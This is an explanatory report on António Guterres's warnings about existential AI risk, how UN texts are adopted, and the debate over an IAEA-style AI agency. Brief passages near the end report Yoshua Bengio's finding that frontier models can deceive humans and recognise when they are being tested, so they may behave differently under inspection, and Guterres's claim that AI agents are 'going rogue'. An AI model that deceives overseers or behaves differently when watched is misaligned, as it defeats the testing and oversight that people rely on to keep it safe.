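# Guterres's warnings about existential AI risk and what UN member states adopted

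## The Secretary-General's powers and how UN texts are adopted

António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, became Secretary-General of the United Nations in January 2017, and his second term ends on 31 December 2026. The Secretary-General heads the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, which can propose rules for the 193 member states but cannot adopt them. In June 2023 Guterres began publicly repeating scientists' warning that artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten humanity's existence. Researchers call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Guterres calls it an "existential threat."

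Guterres also said that he would favour an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Governments have since negotiated several UN texts on AI, and the wording often differs from his. This is partly because of who has the power to write which UN texts.

### The extinction statement of 30 May 2023

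Guterres took up a one-sentence warning that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, had published two weeks earlier, on 30 May 2023. Its signatories call for making it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 300 people had signed by the day of release, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication.

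The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest prize. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The Center checked signatures by email or personal contact. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists signatories from outside American companies, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Bengio, Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council about the risks of AI in September 2026, Bengio and Altman at UN headquarters and Amodei by video, as Shang and Tan (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*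 for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

The signatories listed extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without claiming that the risks were equal. They gave no probability, did not explain how AI might kill everyone, and called for no particular law or institution. The Center kept the sentence short because it thought people found the most severe risks hard to raise and wanted to show how many experts shared the concern. People who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it, and a government could agree with it without committing to anything. The press release's headline went further, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Guterres's paraphrase, that experts had declared AI a threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war", is closer to the headline than to the sentence.

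### What the Charter lets a Secretary-General do

Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, the General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council. The article describes the Secretary-General as the organisation's "chief administrative officer". The Council has fifteen members, and any of the five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a candidate. The contest to succeed Guterres shows how this can delay an appointment. In early December 2026, the Council still could not agree on a name, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Guterres called the Council "paralysed" and blamed divisions among the major powers, according to Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN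 chief election* (2026).

Under Article 98 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General may take part in meetings of the General Assembly and the Security Council. He must carry out the tasks they give him and report to the Assembly every year. Under Article 100, he and his staff may not seek or take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. He can therefore issue a warning without any government's approval.

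None of these articles lets the Secretary-General make a rule for a state. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, whom Diana Roy interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*, called the job "remarkably powerless" but also highly influential, with that influence depending on the office's public platform, public opinion and governments' willingness to cooperate. Guterres acknowledged the limit at a press briefing on 12 June 2023. Asked about the proposed AI agency, he said that "only Member States can create it", according to the UN transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. In October 2026, his deputy spokesperson Farhan Haq said much the same about enlarging the Security Council, replying that the UN leadership could only encourage governments and warn them, according to IANS's *UN chief warns of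 consequences of inaction on UNSC reform* (2026).

### Article 99

Besides speaking out, the Secretary-General may use Article 99 to alert the Security Council to "any matter" that he believes "may threaten" international peace and security. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2019) quotes Dag Hammarskjöld, Secretary-General from 1953 to 1961, as saying that this article more than any other had turned an administrative post into a political one. Rule 3 of the Council's rules of procedure obliges its president to call a meeting when the Secretary-General acts under Article 99, but it does not oblige the Council to do anything at the meeting.

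Secretaries-General have rarely used Article 99, though the count depends on the definition. Sievers and Daws (2026), in *As Secretary-General candidates are encouraged to act under Article 99*, an update to their handbook on Council procedure, found that estimates range from four cases to more than a hundred. The low estimates include only letters that cite the article or clearly invoke it. The high ones include every time a Secretary-General raised a concern with the Council on his own initiative. For instance, Guterres wrote to the Council about the violence in Myanmar in September 2017, then told reporters that he had not formally invoked Article 99, adding that "we sometimes give too much importance to the formalities".

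Guterres has formally invoked Article 99 of the UN Charter once, over Gaza, on 6 December 2023, and never for AI. Governments called the Security Council's meetings on AI. The United Kingdom called one in July 2023 and the United States another in December 2024, and South Korea was planning one for September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France called one in September 2026, as Shang and Tan reported.

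The Gaza letter gives some idea of whether invoking Article 99 over AI would have mattered. UN Geneva's *Gaza* (2023) quotes Guterres's spokesperson calling the article "the most powerful tool that he has". No Secretary-General had expressly cited it since 1989 (Han, 2023, *UN Secretary-General Explicitly Invokes Article 99 Regarding Situation in Gaza*). Two days after the letter, thirteen of the fifteen Council members voted for a ceasefire, the United Kingdom abstained and the United States vetoed the text. Sievers and Daws note that a Secretary-General who suffers such a defeat uses up political capital, may look ineffectual, and invites the question of why one crisis earned a letter and another did not. He may also be asking for a meeting that the Council would have held anyway. That objection is strong on AI, since governments were already convening meetings and inviting him to speak.

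The wording of Article 99 would have allowed Guterres to invoke it over AI. It covers "any matter" that the Secretary-General believes "may threaten" international peace and security, so the danger need not be present. But every case on Sievers and Daws's list, which they call generous, concerns a particular war, coup, siege or hostage crisis. A letter about a technology would have been a first. It would probably have served mainly to attract publicity and to put on formal record that the head of the UN judged AI a possible threat to peace.

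### Four kinds of document

News reports often don't distinguish what "the UN" wants from what it has proposed or what it has decided. These differ in who has to agree and what happens if they do.

| Document | Who has to agree | Force on states |
|---|---|---|
| Speech by the Secretary-General | Nobody | None |
| Secretariat policy brief | Nobody outside the Secretariat | None; it contains proposals |
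| General Assembly resolution | The 193 member states, by consensus or by vote | A recommendation |
| Security Council decision | At least nine of fifteen members, with no veto | Can bind every member state |

Guterres can ask for the most in speeches. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in an address to the Council on 24 November 2026, he called for common baselines for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and independent oversight of AI risks. No government had to respond. A policy brief sets out such requests at length, with reasons and options, usually to influence a negotiation that governments are about to start. Guterres explained the status of these papers in June 2023, when he presented a brief on disinformation and promised a code of conduct to follow. He said the Assembly would not need to approve the code,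 and that companies and governments would take it up voluntarily.

Governments write and adopt General Assembly resolutions. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss almost anything and make recommendations. Under Article 18, each state has one vote, and resolutions need a simple majority of those voting, or two thirds on important questions such as peace and security. States may ignore the Assembly's recommendations without breaking the law, but its decisions on the UN's own affairs are final, including the budget and the creation of new bodies. It can therefore set up a panel of AI experts by resolution, but it cannot use a resolution to make a state or company open its laboratories to them. That would require a treaty, which binds only the states that join it.

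The Security Council is the exception, because all members agree under Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. Under Article 27, a substantive decision needs nine votes, and a permanent member can veto it by voting against it but not by abstaining. States must comply when the Council "decides" that they shall do something, but they generally have a choice when it "encourages" or "calls upon" them to do it. Many Council meetings, including high-level ones, consist of speeches and produce no text.

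### From zero draft to adoption

For large negotiations that every government wants to take part in, the president of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators, usually one from a richer country and one from a developing country. Governments used this process for the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology that includes AI. The co-facilitators gather views and then circulate a zero draft, the first full text that governments negotiate from. Delegations propose changes paragraph by paragraph, and the co-facilitators issue successive revisions. When a version looks close to acceptable, they put it under a "silence procedure", in which the text counts as agreed if no delegation objects by a set deadline. A delegation that objects "breaks silence" and reopens the negotiation. The final draft then goes to the full Assembly.

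An ordinary resolution starts with one government or a small group of governments, called the main sponsors, who write the draft, hold informal meetings on it and recruit co-sponsors. Most drafts go first to one of the Assembly's six main committees. Each committee covers different subjects, and all 193 member states sit on every one. The committee adopts the draft, and the full Assembly then adopts it again, usually in December and with much the same result.

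Two of the committees matter for AI. The First Committee deals with disarmament and international security, including drafts on military AI and autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without human control). The Second Committee deals with economic questions and development, including poorer countries' access to technology. Sponsors can also take a draft straight to the full Assembly. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct or stop, does not clearly belong to either committee. It need not involve a weapon and is hardly a development issue, so a government that wants to raise it has to choose which diplomats to approach.

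UN member states adopt texts by consensus or by recorded vote. For consensus, the chair asks whether there is any objection and, hearing none, declares the text adopted without a vote. Some governments may still dislike the text, but none objected strongly enough to demand a vote. Governments with reservations often state them afterwards, and some "dissociate" themselves from particular paragraphs. A recorded vote produces a public list of which governments voted for, voted against or abstained.

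The choice between consensus and a vote affects a text's wording before it is adopted. A sponsor who wants consensus has to satisfy the most reluctant government that might call a vote, and the easiest way is often to remove a phrase. But a sponsor willing to go to a vote can keep the phrase and lose some support. So a weak text with no recorded opposition and a strong text with a dozen votes against it may reflect much the same spread of opinion.

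### How the IAEA works

In June 2023, Guterres cited the IAEA, which he admired as a "knowledge-based institution" with some regulatory functions, "even if limited". Its founding treaty, the Statute, entered into force in 1957, and it is based in Vienna. Much of its work is assistance rather than enforcement. Its roughly 2,500 staff, many of them scientists and engineers, advise governments on reactor safety and support the use of nuclear techniques in cancer treatment, farming and water management.

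The policing part, known as safeguards, begins when a state tells the agency what nuclear material it holds and where. The state also keeps accounts of every transfer. Inspectors visit the sites, count and weigh items, take samples, and compare the results with the accounts. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved or opened anything. The aim is to notice in time if enough material for a bomb goes missing; for plutonium, the agency's threshold is 8 kilograms. Under this system, a state could run a second programme without declaring it. Iraq did, and inspectors uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency's governing board approved a model Additional Protocol. States that accept it give inspectors more information and access to places they have not declared.

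IAEA inspectors can enter a state because it has agreed to let them. Under Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency that covers all their peaceful nuclear material. The agency depends on the Security Council for enforcement. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can report it to the Council, which can impose sanctions, as it did on Iran in December 2006.

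India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept only the inspections they volunteer for. The same five hold vetoes in the Security Council.

### Three questions for every text

The same questions apply to each text that governments adopted in answer to Guterres.

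1. Does the adopted text name the danger? It does if the agreed words refer to human extinction, to a threat to humanity's existence or to loss of human control over AI. A general mention of "risks" is not enough, since a government worried only about biased hiring software could accept it.
2. Does it create the thing that Guterres requested? A body with members, a mandate and money is a different result from a promise to go on discussing one. The comparison is with what he was asking for at the time, because his requests changed.
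3. Who supported it, who opposed it, and what legal force does it have? For a vote, this means the count and the names of the states against. For a consensus text, it means the reservations that governments put on record. Legal force needs some care, because Guterres did not want binding law everywhere. In June 2023 he argued that in a field moving this fast, norms fixed today would probably be out of date tomorrow, and he preferred codes that governments, companies and others could keep revising. He wanted governments to make binding law where they could draw a clear line, and his example was a ban on autonomous weapons.

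## What Guterres said about AI and existential risk, 2023 to 2026

Guterres spoke about AI at the UN years before he mentioned extinction. In his first address to the General Assembly, in September 2017, he called AI a "game changer" that might have a dramatic impact on labour markets, global security and "the very fabric of societies". Only two other leaders used the words "artificial intelligence" that year, according to the UN transcript of his July 2026 speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

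Guterres spoke for himself about losing control of AI at his first briefing on the subject, in June 2023, and by January 2024 he was calling AI an existential threat without attributing the judgement to anyone. His speeches therefore only loosely fit an account in which he first passed on scientists' warnings and later made them his own. The bigger change came in September 2026, when he began to give the danger a large share of his time and to describe it as already under way. By November he was again talking mostly about weapons, disinformation and resources.

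### June and July 2023

At a press briefing on 12 June 2023 about lies and hatred on digital platforms, Guterres spent a few short paragraphs near the start of his opening statement warning about AI. He said that the alarm bells over generative AI were "deafening" and "loudest from the developers who designed it", and that these experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". That was a stronger claim than the extinction statement had made.

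He then said that people must take the warnings seriously, but that generative AI "must not distract us from the damage digital technology is already doing". Most of the rest was about that damage. In four consecutive sentences, each ending with "now", he said that online hate and lies were causing grave harm, feeding conflict, threatening democracy and undermining public health.

During questions, James Bays of Al Jazeera noted that Guterres had quoted other people on the nuclear comparison and asked for his personal assessment. Guterres replied that AI offered immense opportunities but had a serious problem, "the possible removal of human agency, and that for me is the central question". He wanted to keep AI from developing in a way that "creates a monster that nobody will be able to control". This is close to what researchers mean by loss of control, and he didn't attribute it to anyone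 else. He didn't say how likely it was, or that it would kill anyone. In the same answer he repeated that future catastrophes should not distract from deaths that digital hatred was already contributing to.

From the start, Guterres attributed the warning about extinction to scientists but presented losing control of AI as his own worry. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the chief executive of OpenAI had recently joined a meeting of his senior managers. He found it interesting that the people building the technology were the first to ask for regulation, but added that "it's not clear what exactly some of them mean".

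Five weeks later, on 18 July, the United Kingdom convened the first Security Council debate on AI. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, spent much of his time on deliberate misuse: terrorists and criminals with cheap access to powerful tools, cyberattacks on the basic systems of hospitals and cities, and deepfakes. He also raised the dangers of malfunctioning systems and of AI combined with nuclear weapons or biotechnology. He again attributed the existential warning to others, saying that AI's creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He then said in his own voice that without action on these risks "we are derelict in our responsibilities to present and future generations".

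He also made a legal argument that he had not made in June. The UN Charter opens with a promise to save succeeding generations from war. Guterres read this as a mandate to reduce "long-term global risks" and said, "AI poses just such a risk." He was stating his own view, though it was a mild one, because a long-term global risk can be much less severe than the end of humanity. The argument gave the UN a claim on the subject when the British government was already planning its own summit.

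### Saying it himself: September 2023 to February 2025

Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General kicks off UNGA 78 with high prominence of AI* recounted that Guterres began his General Assembly speech on 19 September 2023 with the floods that had just struck Derna in Libya. He later said AI might lead the world "into more danger than we can control". As in June, he then said that many of the dangers of digital technology had already arrived, and he named the digital divide, hate speech and mass surveillance.

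The British summit at Bletchley Park followed, and Guterres spoke there on 2 November. Although the summit was about the risks of frontier AI, he talked mainly about the gap between AI and the rules for it, rather than extinction. He called the gap wide and growing, and said that governments should base those rules on the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 17 January 2024, Guterres described "serious, even existential threats" from runaway climate chaos and from the "runaway development of artificial intelligence without guardrails". This time he did not attribute the warning to scientists or developers. He did much the same at the General Assembly that September, where he called the rapid rise of new technologies another existential risk, and again at Davos in January 2025, where he named the climate crisis and the unlimited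 expansion of AI as possible existential threats.

The dangers Guterres described were less dramatic than the word "existential" suggests. After calling new technology an existential risk in September 2024, he asked whether AI would bring more conflict, more inequality or easier manipulation. At the Security Council on 19 December 2024, he said that nobody should leave humanity's fate to the "black box" of an algorithm, but he was discussing AI in war. At Davos in 2025, his examples were that "AI can be deceptive, it can disrupt economies". At a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, he focused on the concentration of AI in a few hands and the danger of a world divided into haves and have-nots.

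In these speeches, Guterres mostly used "existential" to mean "very serious". A government worried only about disinformation or monopoly could have agreed with nearly every sentence around the word. He adopted the researchers' vocabulary but hardly ever described how AI might end humanity or escape human control, so his use of the word gave negotiators very little to write down.

### A quieter year: September 2025 to July 2026

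Guterres said almost nothing about existential AI risk in 2025. *Secretary-General's press conference following the start of the 80th Session* opens with a list of troubles that does not name AI, though it includes "new technologies racing ahead without guardrails" between an overheating planet and widening inequalities. A few days later, on 23 September, Guterres (2025) spoke of "the survival of humanity" in *Secretary-General's address to the Opening of the General Debate*, but he was describing the purpose for which governments founded the UN in 1945.

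On 24 September he returned to the Security Council, where he said that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". UN News reported this under the headline *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, which the website Global Issues republished. In the article he talks about AI-enabled targeting, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and fabricated recordings that could set off diplomatic crises, although the headline alone could be read as a warning about extinction. His four priorities were human control over the use of force, coherent global rules, the integrity of information, and help for poorer countries to build AI capacity.

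Others were more pointed than Guterres that week. Newsday reported that a group including senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted governments to sign a binding agreement on "red lines" for AI, to take effect by the end of 2026.

Guterres's speeches refer to more than one kind of control over AI. In January 2026, setting out his priorities for his last year in office, he said the outcome had to be that "humanity steers technology, not the other way around". Global Issues' *UN chief warns of a world in chaos* (2026) places the remark directly after his objection to a handful of companies controlling the algorithms that shape public life. He was asking for society to control the companies. In the Security Council, he usually meant a person's control over a weapon. Safety researchers use the word to mean control over the AI system itself, which he seldom discussed between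 his "monster" remark of June 2023 and the middle of 2026.

Guterres came closer to warning of existential risk in Geneva on 6 July 2026, when he opened the first full Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new yearly UN meeting. He said AI systems "are no longer tools awaiting instruction" and were "making choices with less and less human oversight". He said institutions built to govern machines that follow commands were not ready for "machines that decide", and warned that "some lines, once crossed, cannot be uncrossed". In 2023 he had spoken of a monster that might come, but he was now describing systems that people were already using.

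Yet Guterres left out the most alarming warning from the UN's own experts. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of forty specialists that the UN set up to assess evidence about the technology, had just produced its first report. According to United Nations' *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, the Panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". Guterres told delegates that the science carried three warnings, about speed, power and truth: AI was spreading faster than institutions could adapt, a few companies and countries held most of it, and machine-made lies had become as persuasive as facts. Catastrophic harm was not one of the three, and he raised the loss of human oversight only as an aspect of speed. He had taken a similar line on 1 July, when he presented the Panel's co-chairs to reporters. He described the Panel's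 job as closing a knowledge gap and assessing "the real impacts of AI across economies and societies", according to United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

In the rest of the Geneva speech, Guterres gave frontier systems one sentence, asking for common baselines and common ways to verify risks. He spent several paragraphs on children and set out a pledge with three rules for companies, covering safety tests, sexual abuse images, and what a system must do when a child is in distress. He also made proposals on capacity in developing countries and on the electricity and water that data centres use. He said his "main concern" was autonomous weapons, which he called "killer robots". The word "existential" does not appear in the transcript, although he ended by saying that people alive now might be "the last generation able to set the terms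 on which humanity and machines coexist".

Eleven days later, at China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he said that AI could become humanity's greatest opportunity and also "one of its greatest risks". In the transcript, United Nations' *Secretary-General* (2026), the risk he goes on to discuss is inequality between rich and poor countries. He praised his hosts, calling China's open source strategy "an enormous global success". This fits awkwardly with his speech to the Council in July 2023, when the first difficulty he listed in governing AI was that powerful models were already available to the general public. Open models let a poorer country adapt a system to its own language and needs, which was his point in Shanghai. But nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. He did not mention this trade-off, which matters to anyone worried about losing control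 of AI.

### September 2026

On 16 September 2026, six days before leaders gathered in New York, Guterres told reporters that the world faced "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. Nearly half of his remarks were about AI, according to *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), a UN News story reprinted by Global Issues. At the same point a year earlier, he had given technology one short sentence in a list.

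Reports differ on how he put it. Sputnik's *Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity* (2026) has him naming "the loss of control" over AI, while the UN's own account uses the word "runaway". The UN's account is the safer guide, since Sputnik is a Russian state outlet. The two phrases differ slightly in meaning. He had used "runaway" at Davos in 2024 for an industry developing AI without rules, and in Geneva in July for speed. Safety researchers fear runaway systems, which are a different problem from a failure to regulate the industry. Six days later he made clear that he meant the systems too.

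Guterres included inequality among the existential threats. Inequality may be unjust and destabilising, but hardly anyone thinks it could wipe out humanity. So when he calls something an existential threat, he is not always using the researchers' definition of existential risk.

UN News reported that Guterres also said voluntary pauses in AI development will not work if only a few countries observe them, and that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety". The previous Saturday, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a global slowdown in building more powerful models, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman had supported the idea, according to Sputnik. Guterres neither called for a pause nor rejected one, leaving that decision to governments.

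As in June 2023, he spoke most strongly within days or weeks of a public alarm from the people who build AI. In 2023 he conceded how hard it was for states and international organisations "to compete from the scientific and technical point of view with the platforms", and someone in that position would naturally rely on what developers say against their own interest. By 2026, though, he had a scientific panel to rely on. Its warning of catastrophic harm had reached him by early July, but he did not lead his speeches with it until company leaders spoke up in September, so the developers probably influenced him more than the panel did.

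His farewell address to the General Assembly, on 22 September, went furthest. "Humans are increasingly handing over power to machines," he said, "with Artificial Intelligence agents going rogue", and with autonomous weapons moving from science fiction to military reality. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, often over many steps. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) quotes the line and also reports that the American president refused, later the same day, to accept any international control. In June 2023 Guterres had described uncontrollable AI as something for the world to avoid, but he now stated as fact that some agents were slipping out of control. He did not attribute that claim to scientists, though he did say that AI's developers were now sounding the alarm.

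According to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026), Guterres urged rivals in AI to come together "to manage shared existential risks", as the Cold War rivals had done. His 2023 comparison with nuclear war had been about the size of the danger, but in 2026 he used nuclear history to argue that enemies can cooperate when both might perish. The later comparison is more useful for a diplomat because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of how likely catastrophe is.

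Guterres built this speech around four "tests of power": war and peace, climate, AI, and concentrated wealth. Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, summarised it for Reuters as an appeal to regulate AI, end wars, focus on climate change and overhaul the UN. One of the lines on AI that news agencies picked up was about accountability rather than rogue machines: "The danger is not technology. The danger is technology without accountability." This places the fault with whoever builds or deploys a system and answers to nobody. That concern is compatible with the fear of rogue machines, because an unaccountable company is more likely to release an agent it can't control, but the two suggest different remedies. Accountability requires laws and courts, while an agent that nobody can stop would need testing before release and some means of shutting it down.

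Guterres said that countries leading in AI should share information about emerging safety risks and that governments should work toward a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) adds that he wanted the framework to be backed by independent oversight.

By 24 November, at a Security Council debate on technology and conflict, the emphasis had shifted back. According to Xinhua, Guterres singled out three risks to peace: AI had entered the battlefield, it had "turbocharged" the spread of falsehoods, and it had set off an uncontrolled race between companies and between states. Only the race sounds like September's theme, and the harm he linked to it was strain over energy, water and minerals. The only catastrophe in Xinhua's report of the speech would come from nuclear weapons. He called the possible integration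 of AI with nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe".

His requests that day went further than the dangers he described required. He asked for common baselines for frontier systems, shared methods to verify risks, and matching safeguards, which are measures for someone who fears the most capable models themselves. Deepfakes and water shortages call for other measures. He seems to have kept his September policy but set aside much of the reasoning behind it, possibly because the Council deals with war and its members respond to arguments about war.

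### Other voices at the UN

Most other UN officials put less emphasis on extinction than Guterres did. In his July 2023 speech, Guterres said that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was alarmed that AI could amplify bias, reinforce discrimination and help authoritarian governments watch their citizens. In November 2025 Türk warned that generative AI could become a modern-day Frankenstein's monster, an image similar to one Guterres used in 2023, but the threats he listed were to privacy, political participation, free expression and work.

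At the Geneva meeting in July 2026, Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, talked about sexual deepfakes, almost all of which target women and girls. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said AI was too consequential for a few to shape.

The exception was Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel and had signed the extinction statement. He told the same meeting that tests had shown that frontier models can deceive humans and recognise when they are being tested. These findings matter for loss of control because a system that behaves well only during tests would pass them and still be unsafe. Bengio's co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, spoke about a present harm, the death of a 14-year-old boy after months of conversation with a chatbot. Guterres's own speeches covered both possible future dangers and present harms, and he nearly always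 gave more time to present harms.

### What he asked governments to do

His requests changed along with his language, but not all of them became more ambitious. The clearest example is his request for an AI agency. In June 2023 he said he would favour one inspired by the IAEA. In July he welcomed calls for a UN "entity" and gave as models the IAEA, which conducts inspections; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research and has no regulatory power. In Geneva and Shanghai three years later, he did not ask for an agency.

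| Request | When he made it | What he said later |
|---|---|---|
| An international agency for AI | 12 June 2023, press briefing | July 2023: a UN entity on any of several models. Absent from his speeches of July 2026 |
| A treaty banning autonomous weapons | Before 2023. On 18 July 2023 he set a deadline of 2026 | September 2025: finish "by next year". November 2026: urgently start negotiations |
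| Human control of nuclear weapons | 18 July 2023, Security Council | Repeated there in September 2025 and November 2026 |
| A global framework for the use of AI in counter-terrorism | 18 July 2023, Security Council | Absent from his priorities for the Council in September 2025 and November 2026 |
| Common baselines for frontier AI, and common methods to verify risks | 6 July 2026, Geneva | 24 November 2026: repeated, with safeguards to match the risks |
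| A multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight | 22 September 2026, General Assembly | 24 November 2026: repeated |

In July 2023 Guterres asked governments to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but in late November 2026 he was still asking them to start.

Guterres's counter-terrorism request seems to have lapsed. He had wanted states to regulate and oversee their own use of data-driven tools against terrorism, which would have limited their security services. The Pact for the Future, a broad declaration that member states adopted in September 2024, contains commitments on terrorism but no framework for regulating and overseeing these tools.

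## The proposal for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA

In June 2023 Guterres was one of the most prominent supporters of an international AI agency, but by 2026 he had stopped asking for one. In 2021 a legal scholar in Singapore had outlined an "International Artificial Intelligence Agency" modelled on the IAEA, and in the spring of 2023 several people began publicly calling for something similar. *The Economist* published a call by two AI experts for an international agency on 18 April, according to the references in a 2023 article from the Belgrade think tank CIRSD. In May, Sam Altman cited the creation of the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate, as Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*.

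On 22 May, Altman and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, set out a fuller version in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean future AI far more capable than a system that matches people. They thought the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for any project above a set level of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then implement it before any international body existed.

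The three wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. Models below the threshold would need no licences or audits. This exemption would have suited OpenAI because it covered the company's products at the time, but the plan would also have put its most ambitious future work under international inspection. Support also came from outside the industry. CIRSD names Gary Marcus and Rumman Chowdhury, whom it calls experts on AI ethics, among those pushing for an IAEA-like organisation.

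### What Guterres said he would support

Guterres raised the agency on 12 June 2023 while answering Edith Lederer of the Associated Press, who had asked whether the UN should use its power to convene governments and start a discussion of AI at once. He first announced two steps he could take himself, appointing a scientific advisory board within days and creating an advisory body on AI after a summit in September. He then said that he would look favourably on any initiative by member states, and that he liked the idea of an agency inspired by the IAEA.

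When asked how he envisaged the agency, Guterres added only that governments would have to create it and that he valued the IAEA's expertise and limited regulatory role, which he called a model "that could be very interesting", according to the United Nations transcript. He did not say which AI systems the agency would cover, what its staff could inspect or what would happen to a developer who refused. News24Wire's *UN chief Guterres backs proposal to form watchdog to monitor AI* (2023) described him as backing a proposal by AI executives. He had backed the general idea but none of the details in OpenAI's version.

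Five weeks later, at the Security Council, he broadened the idea further by adding the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to his list of models. Each model would produce a very different body. An IAEA for AI would send inspectors. Under an ICAO for AI, countries could close their markets to products that failed to meet agreed safety standards. An IPCC for AI could not make companies disclose anything they wanted to keep secret.

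Guterres wanted the new entity to help countries benefit from AI, reduce its risks, run whatever monitoring governments agreed on, gather expertise and support joint research for development. Researchers tend to assign these jobs to separate institutions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises an earlier proposal for four kinds of institution: one to assess the science, one to set and monitor standards, one to widen access to the technology and one to run a joint safety research project. Guterres gave most of these jobs to a single organisation. A government that wanted only a research panel could welcome his proposal as readily as one that wanted inspectors, so support for it showed little about how much power governments would accept. He said that "some Member States" had already called for such an entity but did not name them.

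### Objections to the comparison with nuclear material

In the same speech Guterres listed three difficulties with governing AI: powerful models were already available to the public, AI tools could move around the world leaving very little trace, and private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. All three make the IAEA harder to copy, and he did not explain how an AI agency would overcome them.

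Nuclear specialists focused on AI's lack of detectable physical traces. Ian Stewart, a nuclear non-proliferation expert, argued against the model in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023), three days before Guterres endorsed it. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis developed the objection later that month in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). They pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so anyone who controls the material controls the weapon. These materials give off measurable signatures, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software, which people can copy without using it up.

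Even an inspector with full access to an AI system would face a harder job than a nuclear inspector. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector can count centrifuges or measure isotopes without being as capable as the people under inspection, but needs comparable ability to judge what an AI system can do. An agency would therefore need staff and equipment close to those of the leading companies, which would be difficult for a UN body to obtain. Yoshua Bengio also reported to the Geneva meeting in July 2026 that some models recognise when they are being tested, so they might behave differently under inspection, which nuclear material does not.

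The IAEA makes its agreements with states, which control much of the material and infrastructure that a nuclear programme needs. Companies own most frontier AI, so a government that accepted AI inspections would first have to give inspectors a right to enter company sites under its own law. A 2023 proposal for an International AI Organisation would avoid much of this legal problem by having the organisation certify that a country's own regulators met international standards. It was modelled on the international aviation and shipping agencies and the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' rules against money laundering.

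Afina and Lewis also disputed the danger itself. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone in 1945 what nuclear weapons do, but they wrote that in June 2023 there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI. They wanted governments to deal with harms that had already happened, including those to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. They preferred a body like the IPCC, or an expanded International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, together with national product regulators like the US Food and Drug Administration.

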